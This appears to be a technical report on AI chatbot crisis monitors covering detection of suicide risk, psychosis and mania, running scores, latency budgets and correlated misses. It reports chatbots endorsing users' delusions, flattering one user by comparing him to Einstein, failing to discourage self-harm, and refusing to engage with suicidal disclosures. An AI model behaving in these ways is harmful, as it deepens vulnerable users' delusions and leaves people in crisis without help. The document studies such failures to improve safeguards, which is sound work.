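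The primary model may need more than a warning. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on disclosures of suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Replies were risky mainly because the models did not attend to the disclosure, and also because they refused to engage. Telling the models that a message expressed suicidal thoughts made them engage more, but it did not reliably reduce the risk in their replies and sometimes seemed to make the replies worse. Areias and colleagues' system, which improved replies considerably, also gave the primary model instructions on how to respond.

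### Language, dialect, age and culture

Nelson and colleagues used only English messages. *Computational methods for the identification of suicidal ideation*, a review of 25 studies, lists the linguistic and cultural diversity of datasets as an area that needs work. A monitor could easily miss more crises in a language or dialect rare in its training data, but there is little evidence on how many more.

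Translation is one possible remedy. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) compared Arabic and English language models on calls in Levantine Arabic and found that translating the calls into English could preserve accuracy. The finding still needs testing on other data. Crisis line callers have already decided to ask for help, so they may speak more plainly than chatbot users. Translation could also lose idioms that hint at a crisis.

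The same study shows why sensitivity alone is a poor way to compare languages. One multilingual model labelled every case as at risk, so its sensitivity was 100% but its accuracy was only 52%. A company that reported only sensitivity could present a useless monitor as perfect for Arabic speakers.

A monitor can miss local references even in English. Many of Tan and colleagues' messages mention "CB", short for "circuit breaker", Singapore's name for its 2020 lockdown. A monitor trained on American text might not connect the term with months of isolation. Creating such messages artificially can also change how serious the risk appears. Tan's team had language models rewrite many real posts as chat messages, searches or answers to a screening form. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged that about 10% of the rewrites made the risk look greater or smaller than in the original.

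Most of the evidence on age concerns teenagers. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* concludes that chatbots in simulations often miss risk when young people speak indirectly or spread the signs over several messages. It finds almost no research on real-time detection in consumer chatbots, so nobody knows how accurately those products identify suicidal teenagers.

*YouthSafe* (2025) describes a safety classifier trained for young people's conversations with AI. The classifier missed 41% of cases (a sensitivity of 0.59) in a category that combines self-harm, grooming and mental health risks. Its F1 in that category was 0.66, compared with 0.18 for Aegis, a general safety model. It missed some messages in which young people described personal struggles or past trauma without any explicit sign of danger. Some clinicians would not call those messages crises, so the miss rate for suicide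 risk is probably lower than 41%.

Teenagers' ordinary distress can also cause false alarms. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* reports that GPT-4o mini could not clearly separate suicidal language from signs of depression or anxiety without labelled examples in its prompt, so the researchers added eight. To find out whether a monitor misses crises more often in teenagers than in adults, a developer would need to score comparable messages from both groups at the same threshold.

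### Miss rates for direct and indirect disclosures

A monitor built to detect crises seems likely to miss roughly 1% to 12% of those stated directly. Verily's filter missed at most 1.1% of the direct simulated messages and 1.8% of the human-written ones, most of which were probably direct. Areias and colleagues' system missed 12% of crises in messages from the same NVIDIA dataset. Much of that difference may come from how readily each system flags messages. Verily's filter wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless human-written messages, compared with about 2% for Areias and colleagues' system.

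The evidence suggests that purpose-built monitors miss perhaps 10% to 25% of hints that a reader could understand from a single message. Verily's result is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 20%, Mila's classifier missed 11% of its indirect and coded cases, and JUN missed 17% of a mixture of direct and indirect messages. None of these results directly measures how often a monitor misses users' hints, so the true rate could well fall outside this range. General guard models could miss more than 50% of such hints.

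No comparable estimate exists for disclosures that depend on earlier messages, such as denials and private codes. A monitor that scores each message in isolation will miss nearly all of them. One that reads the whole conversation could do much better. Areias and colleagues' system does this, but it has no published results for these kinds of disclosure.

Because the two rates differ so much, a monitor's overall score depends heavily on the share of indirect disclosures in the test. Suppose a monitor misses 2% of direct disclosures and 20% of indirect ones. With Verily's mix, in which 8.9% of the crises are ambiguous, it would miss 3.6% overall. If 30% of real disclosures were indirect, it would miss 7.4%, and about four in five of the people it missed would have spoken indirectly.

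Developers could narrow these ranges with a fairly small study, whose main expense would be finding indirect disclosures. If clinicians read the full history of enough real conversations to identify 200 such disclosures, a monitor's miss rate of 15% would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

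## Psychosis, mania and risk that builds over many messages

A person who is becoming manic or psychotic may be even harder for a monitor to detect than someone who hints at suicide, because they may not think anything is wrong. Suppose Marcus tells a chatbot at 4 a.m. that he has found a mistake in the accepted theory of gravity. He feels better than he has in years and hides nothing. A monitor built to detect suicidal language, however indirect, would find nothing to flag in his messages.

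*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who showed delusional thinking while using chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. About half believed in their own pseudoscientific discoveries, such as faster-than-light travel. Gemini 3 Flash labelled every message. It marked 15.5% of the users' messages, or roughly 28,000, as showing delusional thinking, and only 69 as expressing suicidal thoughts. A monitor that looked only for suicide risk would therefore have flagged almost no messages.

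### Why delusions are hard to detect

Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that a person keeps despite evidence against it. A single message can show what someone believes but seldom shows how they respond to evidence. Each of Marcus's messages might look ordinary on its own, since many healthy people have theories about physics or sleep badly.

Many healthy people hold unusual beliefs. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) points out that clinically significant delusions differ mainly in how firmly people hold them, how much they think about them and how much distress they cause. A monitor can only judge those things over many messages. Moore's team told Gemini not to count common religions, astrology, jokes or fiction as delusions. But one participant started out writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of a character.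 A monitor that always exempts fiction could miss that change.

A chatbot can add to the problem by agreeing with a user's delusions. In the same 19 people's logs, chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs. Mehta and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message raises the odds that later messages will be delusional too, by an amount that fades with every turn. A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot, but the effect halved within half a turn. A chatbot's delusional message had a weaker but longer-lasting effect on its own later messages, with a half-life of 2.5 turns. Those effects accumulated, and the chatbot's influence on itself was on average nearly three times as large as any other influence in the model. Users tended to set off sharp increases in delusional talk, which chatbots then tended to prolong.

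The model fitted the logs much better when it allowed for chatbots influencing users. This is evidence of a feedback loop, but it doesn't prove that chatbots caused anyone's beliefs, because something else could have influenced both the users and the chatbots. The 19 people are also far from typical users.

Long conversations seem to make models' replies worse. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 excerpts from such logs to other models. With 350 earlier messages added, the models failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time when a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%. GPT-5.4 did better than older models, with delusional behaviour in 15.6% of its replies compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o. A version of Grok 4.20 without reasoning reached about 70%.

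A monitor for psychosis should therefore probably score both sides of the conversation. Ash's monitor and MindGuard read only the user's side, so they could not detect whether the chatbot had questioned Marcus's theory or compared him to Einstein, as a chatbot did with one of the 19 participants. The direction of change also matters, because a belief that keeps growing is more worrying than one that stays the same.

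### How well detectors work

Verily's filter has the best published result for psychosis. Nelson and colleagues built a test set that included about 131 simulated messages showing psychosis, alone or with another kind of crisis. The published error counts imply that the filter flagged all of them as crises but put five in the wrong category. However, each message was tested without a surrounding conversation, and there was no category for mania, so a developer can learn little from the result about people like Marcus.

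Results on real conversations are weaker. To check Gemini's labels, Moore and colleagues had three members of their team judge each of 20 user messages for delusional thinking, with three earlier messages as context. Gemini caught 8 of the 10 delusional messages and wrongly marked 4 of the other 10. On 20 messages checked for suicidal thoughts, it caught all 8 real cases and wrongly marked 2 of the other 12. The human raters also agreed less about delusions (κ = 0.53) than about suicidal thoughts (κ = 0.86).

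Even these figures probably overstate Gemini's performance, because the team drew half of each sample from messages that Gemini had already marked. In the randomly chosen half, Gemini caught 19 of 25 cases (76%) across all 28 of the study's categories. Moore and colleagues also warn against using their categories to separate delusional conversations from ordinary ones, because they had no ordinary conversations for comparison.

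*AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) describes an embedding classifier trained on Reddit posts. In testing, it caught 88% of delusion-related posts, and 94% of its flags were correct. The delusion-related posts came from forums on subjects such as paranoia and hallucinations, and the others came from forums on subjects such as cooking and engineering, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise topics. Also, unlike Marcus, people who post on a forum about hallucinations often know that something is wrong.

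Shimgekar's team then ran the classifier over simulated conversations of 34 turns. The scores rose when the simulated user was based on someone from the delusion-related forums, and stayed level or fell for the others. Giving the chatbot the current score made the rise much smaller. A monitor might help by passing its score to the primary model, even before the score is high enough to trigger a flag. Nobody has shown this with real users.

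Distress may be easier to detect than delusion. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, simulated pairs of conversations in which both users became equally distressed but only one was delusional. When asked, the models recognised the distress at similar rates in both. Yet during the most dangerous phase, one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, directed users towards help in 37% of its replies to non-delusional users and only 8% of its replies to delusional ones. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not have this problem. A banner could supply the missing offer of help, but a monitor that looks for distress would still miss someone in a happy manic state.

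Asking the models directly about delusions worked less well. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of delusional messages, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of messages from users who were distressed but not delusional. The best of the four open models, Qwen3-30B, had an F1 of 0.87. A leading model would probably do better than these small ones, but a company that wants a cheap monitor might well choose one of a similar size.

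Most other tests measure the chatbot's replies. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) introduced 16 simulated cases of 12 turns each, scored for whether the chatbot confirms a delusion, enables harm or offers help. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that the share of acceptable replies to signs of delusions, psychosis or mania rose from 27% to 93% after an update. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases and had language models grade the replies. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) argues that existing test designs cannot detect psychosis that builds up over many messages.

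There is far less evidence on detecting psychosis than on detecting suicide risk, and almost none on detecting mania. No published study appears to have measured how often a monitor catches either condition in ordinary users' real conversations. Researchers have thousands of clinician-labelled messages and an audit of 20,000 real conversations for suicide risk, but for users' delusions in real chats they have the 20 messages that Moore's team checked by hand. Mehta and colleagues used the labels from Moore's team, so their accuracy figures are not independent evidence. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) lists basic facts as unknown, including how common AI-associated psychosis is and whether a chatbot can trigger it in someone with no history of mental illness.

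### Carrying information forward

A monitor that rereads only the latest messages (a sliding window) loses most of a very long conversation. The longest conversation in Moore's logs had 5,067 messages, so a window of 20 messages would cover less than half a percent of it.

A running score needs to store only one number. After each message, software multiplies the old total by a number below 1, so that older messages gradually count for less, and adds the new message's score. With a multiplier of 0.8, the total after message t is

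Rₜ = 0.8 × Rₜ₋₁ + sₜ

where sₜ is the score of the new message. Suppose the monitor raises a flag if a single message scores above 0.60 or if the total passes 1.10. Over two days, Marcus sends these invented messages:

| Message | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| "I think physicists have gravity wrong" | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "Barely slept, too many ideas" | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| "You're the only one who sees how big this is" | 0.30 | 0.63 |
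| "My sister says I talk too fast. She can't keep up" | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| "I quit my job today, this matters more" | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| "The same number is on every car. It's meant for me" | 0.40 | 1.19 |

No single message scores close to 0.60, but the total passes 1.10 at the sixth message. The monitor could also score how strongly each of the chatbot's replies endorsed the theory. If every reply scored 0.40 and the software added half of each score to the total, the flag would come at the fourth message, before Marcus quit his job.

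The same rule wrongly flags Elena, whose husband died in the spring. She is sad but in no danger, and each of her messages about him scores 0.25. Her total climbs towards 1.25 and passes 1.10 at the tenth message, although nothing has got worse. The rule eventually flags anyone whose messages keep scoring above 0.22.

A developer could require a rise in the scores as well as a high total. Marcus's last three messages average 0.35, up from 0.25 for his first three, while Elena's average never changes. But the stricter rule would miss someone who is already delusional when the conversation starts and stays that way. To choose between such rules, developers would need long conversations from people like Elena as well as people like Marcus, and they have little of that data.

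A written summary can record why a conversation is worrying, which a running score cannot. One model writes a short note, such as "Marcus has quit his job and is hardly sleeping", and the monitor reads it along with the next message. But summaries can also make a model's replies worse. When Aquilina and colleagues had four open models summarise the conversation before each reply, the odds that a reply directed the user to help fell by about 39%. Agreement with delusions also seemed to increase, perhaps because the models repeated the delusion in their summaries. A monitor's note should probably record what the user said and did without treating the user's explanation as fact.

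The operator may also have an account history, with earlier flags and the times a person writes. This could be especially useful for mania, because timestamps may reflect a reduced need for sleep. However, someone who writes at 4 a.m. three nights in a row could also be working night shifts or feeding a baby. Heavy use is also ambiguous. In Moore's logs, conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, but many people have long conversations with chatbots without becoming delusional.

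### OpenAI's safety summaries

OpenAI's safety summaries, announced in May 2026, are notes on earlier warning signs that can also carry over from one ChatGPT conversation to another. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. If a user talks about suicide on Monday and asks an ambiguous question in a new chat on Tuesday, the note can help ChatGPT recognise the danger. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited but unspecified time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They are separate from the memory that personalises ChatGPT's replies. Mental health experts advised OpenAI on when to create a note, how much earlier context to consider and how long to keep considering it.

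OpenAI reported these improvements in safe responses, which came from the notes together with changes to ChatGPT's training:

| OpenAI's internal test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Long single conversations | 50% | 16% |
| Across conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

GPT-5.5 Instant was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI did not publish the rates before and after the changes. If the 50% is a relative improvement, safe responses could have risen from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%, and in the second case most responses in dangerous conversations would still be unsafe. The company designed the scenarios, defined a safe response and scored the results. Outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the notes. Because the tests measured ChatGPT's replies, they don't show how often the model that writes the notes misses a warning sign.

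In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a concern because a mistake in a note could affect later conversations until the note expires. Users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes in everyday chats, which suggests that the notes do little harm to those chats. OpenAI did not report how many people who were never at risk had a note written about them.

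The system covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI has not extended it to psychosis or mania, although the company estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of either.

### The privacy objection

A note that someone was suicidal last week is sensitive health information, and the person may not know it exists. Users who learn that a chatbot keeps such notes may disclose less. Mehta and colleagues warn that automatic labels for delusion could stigmatise people, lead to needless account restrictions and increase surveillance. Others could use similar methods to find and exploit vulnerable people. Mehta's team considers its own labels unfit for clinical triage, population screening or automated enforcement.

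Hidden notes about a person's mental state could harm some people with psychosis more directly. Three of the 19 people in Moore's study felt that they were being watched. Discovering such notes could easily strengthen that belief.

One reply is that the notes can be narrow and short-lived, as OpenAI says its summaries are. A few safety facts that soon expire reveal much less than the chat history many services already store. An operator could keep even less, either a yes-or-no label for each message, which is all Mehta's model needs, or a single running score. But a user can't easily challenge a bare number, and a reviewer can't check whether it came from a real warning sign or from Elena's grief.

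A note that expires after a few days works better for suicide risk than for psychosis. It could connect Monday's suicidal remark with Tuesday's question, but delusions may develop over months. Some of the people Moore and colleagues studied exchanged tens of thousands of messages across hundreds of conversations. A short-lived note would miss much of that gradual change, and keeping it for months would give up most of the privacy protection.

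Without a measured error rate for psychosis among ordinary users, an operator would struggle to justify keeping long-term notes on everyone. It could instead keep them for people who ask, such as someone who has had a manic episode and wants to be warned about another. Mehta and colleagues recommend human review and a way for people to contest decisions, and users can contest a note only if the operator lets them see it.

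## How quickly a monitor must act

The running score flagged Marcus one message after he said he had quit his job. A faster computer would not have flagged him sooner, because the score needed more messages to reach the threshold. Computing time, the milliseconds or seconds a monitor takes to score a message, is only one source of delay. A person may also send several messages before the first flag, and if the flag goes to a reviewer, there is a further delay until the reviewer acts. OpenAI aims for human review within an hour, which is thousands of times longer than most monitors need to score a message.

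Shortening one delay can lengthen another. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation may catch a crisis several messages earlier but needs more computing time. A lower threshold also raises flags earlier, but it sends reviewers more false alarms. Suppose one reviewer can read 30 flags an hour, and a lower threshold raises the number of flags from 28 to 40 an hour. The backlog then grows by 10 flags an hour, and after six hours a new flag waits two hours.

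The acceptable computing time depends on what the flag does. If the flag is meant to change the chatbot's reply, the monitor has to finish before the user reads that reply. A helpline banner can appear a few seconds late without much harm. If the flag goes into a reviewer's queue, half a second of computing time hardly matters.

### Measured computing times

Developers of crisis monitors rarely publish timings. ROOST calls Mila's classifier "low-latency" and notes that it can run without a GPU, the kind of chip that usually runs language models. Farinhas and colleagues consider large reasoning models too slow for real-time use. Neither gives a measured time. In the test on 200 segments from a mental health chatbot, a prompted general model took less than a second per check on average.

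More detailed timings exist for general safety models, which often have the same design as crisis monitors. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) timed a small encoder and several guard models on texts of 64 to 1,024 tokens. *BabelSafe* (2026) timed guard models on multilingual safety tests. Both used an A100, an NVIDIA GPU from 2020. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) and *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) used the newer H100.

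| Monitor | GPU | Computing time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard, an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters | A100 | 0.03 to 0.07 s | Zaratiana and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | A100 | 0.11 s | *BabelSafe* |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | A100 | 0.42 to 0.45 s | Zaratiana and colleagues |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | A100 | 0.42 to 0.49 s | Zaratiana and colleagues |
| Streaming guards, 0.3B to 8B | H100 | 0.002 to 0.010 s per token of the reply | Kavumba and colleagues |
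| ARBITER, a reasoning guard | H100 | 0.66 s, against 0.07 s for a guard without reasoning | *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, a reasoning guard | A100 | 13.3 s | *BabelSafe* |

The comparison is rough because the studies used different texts and software. MindGuard is a fine-tuned Qwen3Guard, so it would probably take just under half a second on an A100. Newer hardware is much faster. *Exstill* (2026) reports that a model the size of a 4-billion-parameter guard generates a 14-token verdict in 39 milliseconds on NVIDIA's B300, not counting the time to process the conversation.

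How much a monitor writes can affect its speed more than its size does. Qwen3Guard's 4B and 8B models took almost the same time because both write out a structured label, one token after another. ShieldGemma 27B writes only "Yes" or "No" and took 0.09 to 0.31 seconds, less than either Qwen3Guard model. Reasoning models are slow because they write much more before they reach a verdict. *Protect* (2025) describes a guard that avoids part of this delay by sending its verdict first and writing the explanation afterwards. Software can act on the verdict immediately and a reviewer still gets a reason, but an explanation written afterwards can't make the verdict more accurate.

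GLiGuard was nearly as accurate as the larger Qwen3Guard 8B, with an average F1 for harmful prompts of 87.7 compared with 88.7. But those tests covered general harms, and Zaratiana and colleagues still want to make the encoder less sensitive to harmless uses of alarming words. A crisis monitor with that weakness would flag remarks such as "this job is killing me".

Some published times don't measure how long a user would wait. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) lists 25 milliseconds per prompt for gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, which is six times the size of the model that took 13.3 seconds. The GPU processed all the test prompts as one large batch, so 25 milliseconds is each prompt's share of the total time, and a single prompt could have taken seconds. An operator can use this figure to estimate how many GPUs to buy, but should measure the wait separately, at the busiest time of day.

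### A time budget for one exchange

Suppose Dana sends her message about the missed shift to a chatbot that runs on an NVIDIA A40, an older and slower GPU. *HARISSA* (2026) reports that a model with 27 billion parameters takes 223 milliseconds to read a prompt on this GPU and about 50 milliseconds to write each token. Dana would see the first word after 0.27 seconds and the end of a 100-token reply after 5.2 seconds.

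The monitor is a 4-billion-parameter model on a second A40. It takes 83 milliseconds to read the prompt and 17 milliseconds to generate each token, so a ten-token label is ready after 0.25 seconds. The table's figures for the check that reads the reply as it streams are based on an assumed faster guard that takes 36 milliseconds per sentence.

| When the check runs | First words appear | First verdict | What a flag can still change |
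|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reply | 0.53 s | 0.25 s | The whole reply |
| Beside the reply | 0.27 s | 0.25 s | The whole reply, if the app holds the first word until the verdict |
| During the reply, by sentence | 0.75 s | 0.75 s | Any sentence not yet shown |
| After the reply | 0.27 s | 5.4 s | The banner and the next reply |

Running the monitor at the same time as the primary model is the best choice here. Both models start when Dana presses send, and the monitor's verdict arrives just before the first word of the reply is ready. If the monitor flags her message, the app can discard the draft and start again with instructions for a crisis. Dana would then see the first words after about 0.53 seconds, the same delay as if the monitor ran first, but users whose messages are not flagged would have no added wait. The operator would pay for a few discarded drafts.

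This only works if the monitor finishes at about the time the primary model produces its first word. A monitor that reasons for 137 tokens, the average for gpt-oss-safeguard 120B in *Paved with True Intents*, would need 2.4 seconds on the same GPU. If the reply weren't held back, Dana would have seen about 44 tokens of it by then. If it were held back until the monitor finished, Dana would wait about nine times longer than normal for the first words. In a cascade, only users whose messages the fast first check had flagged would wait that long.

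A check after the reply can use the whole exchange, including any help the chatbot has offered. But if the reply was harmful, Dana has probably read most of it by then. The budget also leaves out network and queueing delays, which can easily be longer than the differences between the rows.

### Checking a reply while the chatbot writes it

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the delay that sentence-by-sentence checking adds to a 160-token reply split into 16 short pieces. If the primary model pauses for each 36-millisecond check, the delays add up to 576 milliseconds. If it writes the next piece while the guard checks the previous one, the whole reply finishes only 36 milliseconds late at generation speeds of up to 160 tokens per second. The user still has to wait for the first complete sentence, so this check has the slowest start in Dana's time budget.

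Other guards check every token. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming version of Qwen3Guard that flags a reply once two tokens in a row look unsafe, so a single odd word does not trigger a flag. The report gives the guard's speed only in relative terms, but Kavumba and colleagues timed two similar guards built on small Qwen3 models at 4.3 and 4.9 milliseconds per token on an H100.

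Such a guard has to keep up with the primary model. If the guard takes r milliseconds per token and the primary model takes g, the user sees about r/g − 1 further tokens, rounded up, before a stop takes effect. When r is smaller than g, the user sees none. The slowest guard that Kavumba and colleagues tested took 9.5 milliseconds per token and their faster chatbot took 9.8, so even in that pairing the guard just kept pace. With a guard that took 30 milliseconds, the user would have seen three more tokens.

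A monitor that reads the primary model's internal states can also cause a noticeable delay. *ADTGuard* (2026) reports that one such monitor adds 2.3 milliseconds per token, or about 1.2 seconds over a 512-token reply.

A guard model that checks a reply early has less text to judge. "I understand why you feel that way" could introduce an offer of help or an endorsement of suicide. On Yu and colleagues' test set, GPT-5.5 caught only 19% of unsafe replies by the end of the first sentence but 89% by the sixth. WildGuard, an older guard model, caught 48% by the first sentence but wrongly flagged 45% of the safe replies. SentGuard, which was trained on unfinished replies, caught 55% by the first sentence and 90% by the second. Across five tests, it wrongly flagged an average of 7.4% of safe replies. These tests covered many kinds of harm, and a bad reply to a suicidal user may be harder to recognise.

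A guard can also flag early because it is classifying the user's message instead of the reply. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) tested for this using pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. A guard with conventional training classified both replies correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. A crisis monitor with this fault might stop a careful reply to a suicidal user as readily as a harmful one. Lenin and colleagues reduced the problem by adding training examples in which the reply turns harmful partway through.

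Even when a monitor correctly stops a reply, a person who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts may see the chatbot break off mid-sentence. Farinhas and colleagues warn that disengaging from a user can itself be a safety failure in mental health support. The app should therefore replace the rest of the reply with a supportive message, not an error message.

### Counting the messages before a flag

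Sensitivity gives a monitor the same credit for a flag on the second message as for one on the fiftieth. Researchers who run eRisk, a series of competitions on spotting depression and other risks in people's online posts, use a measure that penalises late flags. It is called early risk detection error (ERDE), and lower scores are better. *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) gives the cost for each user as:

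- c_fp for a false flag
- c_fn for a missed case
- c_tp × (1 − 1/(1 + e^(k − o))) for a correct flag after k messages
- 0 for a harmless user left unflagged

The number o is a soft deadline. A correct flag receives almost no penalty well before o, half of c_tp at o, and nearly all of c_tp soon after. The first eRisk competition set c_fp to about 0.13 and both c_fn and c_tp to 1, so a very late flag receives the same penalty as a miss. *Detecting Early Onset of Depression from Social Media Text* (2020) justifies this by the serious consequences of finding a person at risk too late.

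A system is rated by its average penalty over all users. In one example, Marcus was becoming delusional, while Elena was grieving but in no danger. A simple running score flagged Marcus at his sixth message, and adding the chatbot's replies flagged him at his fourth, but both rules wrongly flagged Elena. Requiring a rise in risk avoided flagging Elena and still flagged Marcus at his sixth message.

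| Rule | Cost for Marcus, o = 5 | Cost for Elena | ERDE, o = 5 | ERDE, o = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple running score | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Chatbot's replies added | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Rise required | 0.73 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.00 |

The rule that includes the chatbot's replies is best with a deadline of five messages. With a deadline of 50, both of Marcus's flags count as early, and the rule that does not flag Elena is best. The best system also depended on the deadline in a 2023 contest on Spanish messages. *Early Detection of Depression and Eating Disorders in Spanish* (2023) reports that one team's system scored best with a deadline of 30 messages, but a baseline model scored best with a deadline of five.

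ERDE needs changes before developers can use it for crisis monitors. It measures delay from a user's first message rather than from the first sign of danger. If Dana chatted about work for 40 messages and hinted at suicide in the next one, a monitor with a deadline of five messages would get the same score whether it flagged the hint immediately or missed it. Developers could instead count from the first message that clinicians label as risky, although clinicians sometimes disagree about which message that is. The penalty of 0.13 for a false alarm also needs replacing, because it is the share of users in the competition who were depressed (52 of 401) and doesn't measure the harm a false alarm does.

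*Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications* (2018) objects that a fixed number of messages means something different for each user, and proposes measuring delay as a percentage of the user's messages. That works for finished histories but not during a live conversation, because its final length is unknown. A simpler option is to report sensitivity alongside the median number of messages between the first sign of risk and the flag. Developers should also report the delay in minutes, because five messages may take two minutes or several days.

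### When the monitor times out or crashes

*Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes an embedding classifier with a median time of 41 milliseconds, but 1% of its checks took more than 326 milliseconds. If a service with ten million messages a day stopped waiting after 326 milliseconds, about 100,000 of them would go unchecked. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.05%, about 50 of the unchecked messages would contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. An operator should count those 50 as misses. A monitor with 99% sensitivity that fails to finish 1% of its checks catches about 98% of crises, so it misses about twice as many as its test results suggest.

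The operator has to decide in advance what the app does if the monitor returns no verdict. Letting the reply through is the least disruptive choice. Nearly all unchecked messages are harmless, and the primary model may offer help by itself. But if the monitor crashes overnight, users in crisis get no banner, and the failure may go unnoticed because the chatbot still seems to work normally.

Holding replies until the monitor recovers makes sense if the primary model often handles crises badly, because no reply goes out unchecked. But a long outage then shuts the chatbot down for everyone, including a person who has just written that she wants to die. Silence or an error message could feel like rejection to her.

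The app could also show a helpline banner whenever a check fails, since a fixed banner needs no working model. In the earlier example, this was worth doing when the chance of a crisis was above about 0.5%. The chance for an unchecked message on a general chatbot is well below that, at 0.05%. On a mental health chatbot it may be high enough. It was 3.7% per user turn in MindGuard's test conversations, though psychologists had written some of those to be high-risk.

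When the monitor is unavailable, a general chatbot should probably let most replies through but keep a simple backup running. A keyword list on a separate server would still catch many explicit statements, and the app could show a banner when the list finds a match or when the monitor had already flagged the conversation. The operator can queue unchecked messages and score them once the monitor recovers, since a banner that appears ten minutes late may still reach someone who needs it. If the primary model is known to give dangerous replies, though, the app should hold the reply in these higher-risk conversations and show a short supportive message with a helpline number instead.

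## Whether the monitor and the primary model miss the same crises

When a monitor crashes or overlooks a hint, the user can still get help if the primary model recognises the danger and responds. How often that happens depends on whether the two models tend to miss the same crises. If both overlook indirect hints, together they protect users much less than their separate miss rates suggest. This is called correlated failure, in which two safeguards miss the same cases more often than chance would predict.

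Suppose the monitor misses 15% of crises and the primary model fails to offer crisis help in 10%. If the misses are independent, the primary model fails in 10% of the crises that the monitor missed, so the end-to-end miss rate is 10% of 15%, or 1.5%. If instead the monitor misses every crisis that the primary model misses, the end-to-end miss rate is 10%, the same as with no monitor.

### How correlation changes the end-to-end miss rate

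For each crisis, let X be 1 if the monitor misses it and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y be the same for the primary model. The average of X is the monitor's miss rate, m, and the average of Y is the primary model's miss rate, p. The product XY is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the end-to-end miss rate, b. The covariance of X and Y is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, or b − mp. X has a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)), and Y has one of √(p(1 − p)). The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations:

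ρ = (b − mp) / √(m(1 − m)p(1 − p))

Solving for b gives

b = mp + ρ√(m(1 − m)p(1 − p))

In the example, mp is 0.015 and the square root is 0.107. A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.015 + 0.5 × 0.107, or about 6.9%. For 1,000 crises:

| Correlation | Crises that both miss | Share of the monitor's misses that the primary model also misses |
|---|---|---|
| −0.14 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 15 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 36 | 24% |
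| 0.5 | 69 | 46% |
| 0.79 | 100 | 67% |

The correlation can't go above 0.79 here because the two miss rates differ. The monitor misses 150 crises and the primary model misses 100, so the primary model must catch at least 50 of the 150.

Two safeguards can tend to miss the same crises even if they have nothing in common, because some crises are harder to detect. Suppose 20% of crises are indirect. The monitor misses 55% of the indirect crises and 5% of the direct ones, and the primary model misses 40% and 2.5%. Their overall miss rates are then 15% and 10%. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both miss 4.5% of all crises, three times the 1.5% found by multiplying the overall rates. The correlation between their misses is 0.28.

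A less accurate monitor can therefore protect users better if it misses different crises from the primary model. An operator who chooses a monitor by its sensitivity alone could pick the worse one. A monitor that misses 30% of crises, with a correlation of 0.1 between its misses and the primary model's, leaves an end-to-end miss rate of 4.4%, compared with 6.9% for the monitor that misses 15% with a correlation of 0.5.

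### Where shared errors come from

If an operator builds the monitor and the primary model from the same base model, both are likely to interpret an ambiguous remark the same way. Even unrelated models learn from much of the same public text, so a slang word that rarely appears online may be unfamiliar to both. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and check software, warns that buying models from different vendors is weak evidence of independence. Vendors train on overlapping text, adapt the same base models and use the same tests.

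If the primary model labels the monitor's training data, the monitor may also learn to miss the hints that the primary model misses. Evaluations can have the same problem. When Farinhas and colleagues tested MindGuard with a chatbot, GLM-4.6 was the simulated patient, the labeller and the judge, so the test could easily have missed hints that GLM-4.6 doesn't recognize.

Both models may also lack the same context. If each reads only the last ten messages, neither can connect a farewell with bad news from an hour earlier. *SuiChat-CN* (2026), a test of more than 40 language models on Chinese group chats, reports that most became notably worse at detecting suicide risk without the surrounding conversation. An operator can reduce these shared misses by giving the monitor a longer history than the primary model gets.

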